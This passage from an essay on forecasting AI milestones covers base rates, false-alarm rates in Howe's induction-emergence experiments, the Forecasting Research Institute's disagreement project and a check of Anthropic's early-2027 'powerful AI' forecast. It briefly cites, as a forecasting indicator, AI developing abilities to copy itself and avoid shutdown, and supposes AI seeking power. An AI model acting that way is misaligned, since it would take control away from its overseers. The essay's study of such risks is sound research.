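Here k is the weight given to the overall rate, expressed as a number of events. The more alike the classes are, the larger k should be, because the other classes are then better evidence about the one in question. Laplace's rule is the same formula with an overall rate of 50% and k set to 2.

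The next table separates OpenAI from the other companies so that no event counts twice. Together, the three groups had 34 successes in 75 attempts, or 45%.

| Group | Own rate | Pooled, k = 2 | Pooled, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research goals (1 of 1) | 100% | 64% | 48% |
| Other companies' forecasts (0 of 5) | 0% | 13% | 36% |
| State of AI Report (33 of 69) | 48% | 48% | 47% |

Pooling moves the two extreme rates much closer to the middle and barely changes the well-supported one. Statisticians can estimate k from how much the rates vary between groups when there are many groups, but three are too few.

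For OpenAI's 2028 goal, the pooled estimates range from 48% to 64%. These are probably too high, because the formula uses only counts of successes and doesn't account for an automated researcher being much harder to build than an intern.

### Signals that came to nothing

A base rate measures how often an outcome occurs. To use an early signal, a forecaster also needs its false-alarm rate, which is how often the signal appears when the milestone will not be reached. This rate is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, and for AI milestones it is usually unknown.

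People write histories of achievements and look back for the signs that preceded them. They seldom write about promising results that led nowhere. Researchers move on to other projects, and companies stop mentioning the product. Many disappointments also have no clear date of failure, since supporters can always say that the milestone is still coming. Cruise's good safety record is well documented as a misleading early sign mainly because the company's collapse made the news.

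Signals look stronger than they are when the record omits failures that followed them. Suppose a forecaster finds 20 milestones that AI reached and five that it did not. An impressive demonstration preceded 16 of the 20 and one of the five. The likelihood ratio appears to be 80% divided by 20%, or 4, which would raise a 30% forecast to 63%. Now suppose that AI actually missed 50 milestones, most of them since forgotten, and that demonstrations preceded 25 of the 50. The true ratio is 80% divided by 50%, or 1.6, and the forecast should rise only to 41%.

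Nobody can fully recover such a record afterwards. Researchers can instead create comparable events, including failures, or forecasters can write down beforehand which signals they will count.

### Training runs built to fail

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained many small neural networks to produce both cases where induction emerged and cases where it did not. Induction is the ability to recognise a repeated sequence and predict that it will continue as it did before. Networks often acquire it suddenly, while their average prediction error falls smoothly. Induction needs an internal component that uses the word just before the current one, and the formation of this component was the early signal.

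Howe trained 30 networks on an artificial language with identical settings except for the seed, the number that sets a network's random starting point. Induction appeared after between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps. The precursor appeared 825 to 1,125 steps earlier, with a median lead of 975 steps, or about 15% of the run. Howe used 15 of the networks to set a forecast window 300 steps wide, and induction appeared within that window in all of the other 15. A rule based on the network's prediction error ranked the runs from earliest to latest equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps because it detected the change as it was happening.

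Unusually, the study included runs designed to fail. Howe trained ten networks on text with no repetition, which gave them nothing from which to learn induction, and five single-layer networks, which cannot perform it. A later test on a wider network added three more runs in which induction was blocked. The precursor rule raised no false alarms in these 18 runs.

That record is still consistent with a substantial false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 15%, there would be about a 5% chance (0.85^18) of seeing no false alarms in 18 blocked runs, so 15% is roughly the 95% upper limit. Laplace's rule gives a central estimate of 1/20, or 5%. Since the signal appeared before every success, the likelihood ratio is about 20 at the central estimate and between 6 and 7 at the upper limit. Seeing the signal would raise a 30% forecast to about 90% at the central estimate and 74% at the upper limit.

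Even the upper limit applies only to failures of the same kind. Howe next designed a language in which looking at the previous word is useful in itself, then blocked induction in ten more runs. The precursor formed in all ten, so the rule that had given no false alarms in 18 earlier failures now gave one every time. The reference-class problem therefore arises even in a laboratory where one person controls every detail. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of the ability in the network's behaviour, gave no false alarms in all 33 blocked runs across the study. By the same calculation, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about 9%.

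Howe also fixed the timing rule in advance and tested it on new runs. It was right for ten out of ten wider networks and nine out of ten networks trained on a different language. But halving the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes at each step, more than doubled the gap between precursor and ability. The gap turned out to be a proportion of the run instead of a fixed number of steps. Across 80 runs, the precursor typically appeared 84% of the way to the ability, so multiplying its time by 1.19 gave a good forecast. A version of this rule with a range of multipliers, also fixed in advance, succeeded in five out of five runs at a new learning rate.

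There is some evidence that the order of events carries over to larger models. Howe checked seven sets of published training snapshots from three model families, with models of up to about a billion parameters, and the precursor came first in all seven. The snapshots can't show whether the timing rule works for individual runs, because each set of settings has only one run.

Forecasting important abilities in the largest systems would be much harder. Most abilities that worry people have no known precursor, unlike induction. A company usually trains its largest model once and has no blocked versions for comparison, although Howe suggests it could make some by removing the training data an ability needs. Companies also change their training methods often. In an earlier part of the study, the monitor that best avoided false alarms under the original conditions gave no useful warning after Howe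 trained the networks differently. A milestone such as automating AI research also depends on many abilities and on how people use them. The finding is strong evidence that some sudden abilities give advance warning, but the 15% lead and the false-alarm rates should not be applied to large systems.

### Indicators for a disagreement about catastrophe

Forecasters can't create failed versions of a whole industry for comparison, but they can name the indicators that would change their minds before anyone knows how those indicators will turn out. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute project. They brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the groups looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their estimates of the chance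 that AI causes human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100.

The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20% during the project, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Lack of effort does not explain the remaining gap, because the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median worried participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

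One of the best indicators was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the disagreement between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

Mathematically, a single indicator can rarely narrow the disagreement much more. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk at 20%, gives the indicator a 50% chance of appearing, and would move to 25% if it appears and 15% if it doesn't. A sceptic puts the risk at 1%, gives the indicator a 10% chance, and would move to 5.5% if it appears and 0.5% if it doesn't. Their forecasts are now 19 percentage points apart. If the indicator appears, both forecasts rise and the gap becomes 19.5 points. If it doesn't, the gap falls to 14.5 points. If the chance of the indicator appearing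 is 30%, midway between their views, the expected gap is 16 points.

If the two forecasters had agreed on the indicator's probability, the expected gap between their estimates would have stayed at 19 points. A forecaster who expects evidence to move their estimate in a particular direction should already have moved it, so the average of their possible future estimates equals their present one. The average future gap between two forecasters therefore equals the present gap if they agree on the indicator's probability and the same forecaster has the higher estimate whatever the indicator shows. Indicators help to settle a dispute only if the two sides assign different probabilities to the results.

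The worried group and the sceptics expected similar things for a long time to come. Both gave a chance of about 90% that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Results from before 2030 can hardly test that difference.

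Several indicators together might close more of the gap, but ten that each close 5% of it would not close half, because their results are probably correlated. If AI were found to seek power, for example, other alarming results would probably turn up too. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how the indicators were correlated. The low figure also partly reflects how far away 2100 is. Indicators should be much more informative about a milestone due within two years.

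### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

Anthropic made such a forecast in March 2025, telling the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on their own. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written by Ryan Greenblatt in November 2025, made the forecast easier to check by proposing that such a system should be able to do nearly all AI research without human help, along with most remote scientific and office work. Greenblatt would count the forecast as false if AI obviously could do none of these things by the start of July 2027.

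Anthropic had not said what should happen before powerful AI arrived, apart from Amodei's forecast about code, so Greenblatt worked out the steps. He took the *AI 2027* scenario, compressed the remaining events into 60% of the time, and worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027. The last column below is a judgement based on evidence available in early December 2026.

| Due | Step | Reached by December 2026? |
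|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers work 1.8 times as fast; AI completes most tasks that take an engineer a day | Speed probably; tasks apparently not |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; AI completes most two-week tasks | Speed disputed; tasks no |
| September 2026 | 5 times as fast; AI completes most tasks that take many months | Probably not |
| October or November 2026 | AI usually completes huge software projects that are easy to check | Largely, and months early |
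| December 2026 | AI does all research engineering | No |
| February 2027 | AI does all AI research | Not yet due |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | Not yet due |

Greenblatt gave the forecast a 6% chance and expected progress to be three to four times slower than in its timeline, so that December 2026 would look roughly like the timeline's step for March. The two sets of predictions for 2026 therefore differed, as they must for an indicator to be useful.

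Estimates of the speed-up vary widely. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites an average of 4x from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, 2x from its co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, and 1.7x from Greenblatt for all the human work in AI research. Staff surveys deserve limited weight. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* concluded that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

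The choice of estimate greatly affects later dates. Kokotajlo's simple model assumes that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months. At 20 times normal speed, a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding, a point close to the December step. The model reaches 20 times in about May 2028 if the speed in August 2026 is 2 times normal, and in about September 2027 if it is 4 times.

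According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of R&D Acceleration* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster overall, but not yet twice as fast. This does not rule out a large gain for engineers, since Redwood Research estimated that making them ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%.

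Success rates on tasks are a more direct test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, OpenAI's agents were still failing at most tasks of up to a day, seven months after the timeline required them to succeed. If the odds of success on the longer tasks keep growing at the same rate, the success rate will reach 50% in about February 2027, eleven months late. Agents also succeeded at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users, while the June step had included a whole project of this kind.

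These figures are for OpenAI, but the forecast was Anthropic's. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) also notes OpenAI's warning that changes in which tasks its researchers choose to hand over may explain part of the improvement. However, Anthropic's own data point the same way. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic describes Claude as leading a piece of research when it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached the next level, full autonomy, in any area, and the February 2027 step requires full autonomy for nearly all the work.

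People also still supply most of the important ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI's researchers on the main stage of training credited every central idea to a person. Infobae reports that for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. For both models, researchers working on later training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

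AI became largely able to do long, easily checked software tasks earlier than expected. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt cites a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own. He estimates that by March AI had at least an even chance of completing easily checked software tasks that would take a person a month, provided they needed few new ideas. On two projects that would take 3 to 30 years of human work, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth after one or two hours of human guidance at the start. AI can write its own tests for such projects and correct its mistakes until the program passes. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), by a METR researcher, found that January forecasts of the year's progress in software looked much too conservative a month later.

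This early success was a weaker signal of powerful AI than the timeline implied. Greenblatt points out that little AI research involves tasks that are easy to check, because much of it requires expensive experiments or good judgement about which ideas to pursue. Still, this and other new evidence raised Greenblatt's estimate of the chance that AI would do all AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 for all the new evidence together.

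The same year's evidence can thus make a 2028 milestone more likely and an early 2027 one less likely. Greenblatt anticipated this in 2025, writing that if progress fell between the two forecasts, Greenblatt's own dates would generally move earlier and Anthropic's should move later. For the early 2027 forecast, suppose AI would be this far behind the timeline 10% of the time if powerful AI were about to arrive and 90% of the time if it were not, a likelihood ratio of 1/9. Someone who started at 50%, which is how Greenblatt read Anthropic's claim, should now be at 10%, and someone who started at 6% should be below 1%.

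Even when indicators are named in advance, people can disagree about what they mean. Sarma and colleagues proposed that governments revisit their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, or completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself. AI has passed the second threshold for projects that are easy to check. Whether it has passed the first depends on what "substantially" means. Claude led only 26% of Anthropic's research work, but it either led or collaborated on more than 90%.

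Anthropic's forecast could have a similar problem in July 2027. Amodei's description of powerful AI includes proving unsolved mathematical theorems, which AI has now done repeatedly. Someone who emphasizes the theorems could claim the forecast came true, but it would be false under Greenblatt's test if AI still could not do the research and office work.

Amodei's own dates have moved. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* reported in January 2026 that he thought powerful AI could be two years away. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was likely if AI's growth trends lasted "only a year or two longer", which means mid-2027 to mid-2028. In 2025, a reader of *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected Anthropic either to update its forecast or to drop it quietly. Greenblatt wrote down the original date, the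 steps and the cut-off, so a miss would still be on record.
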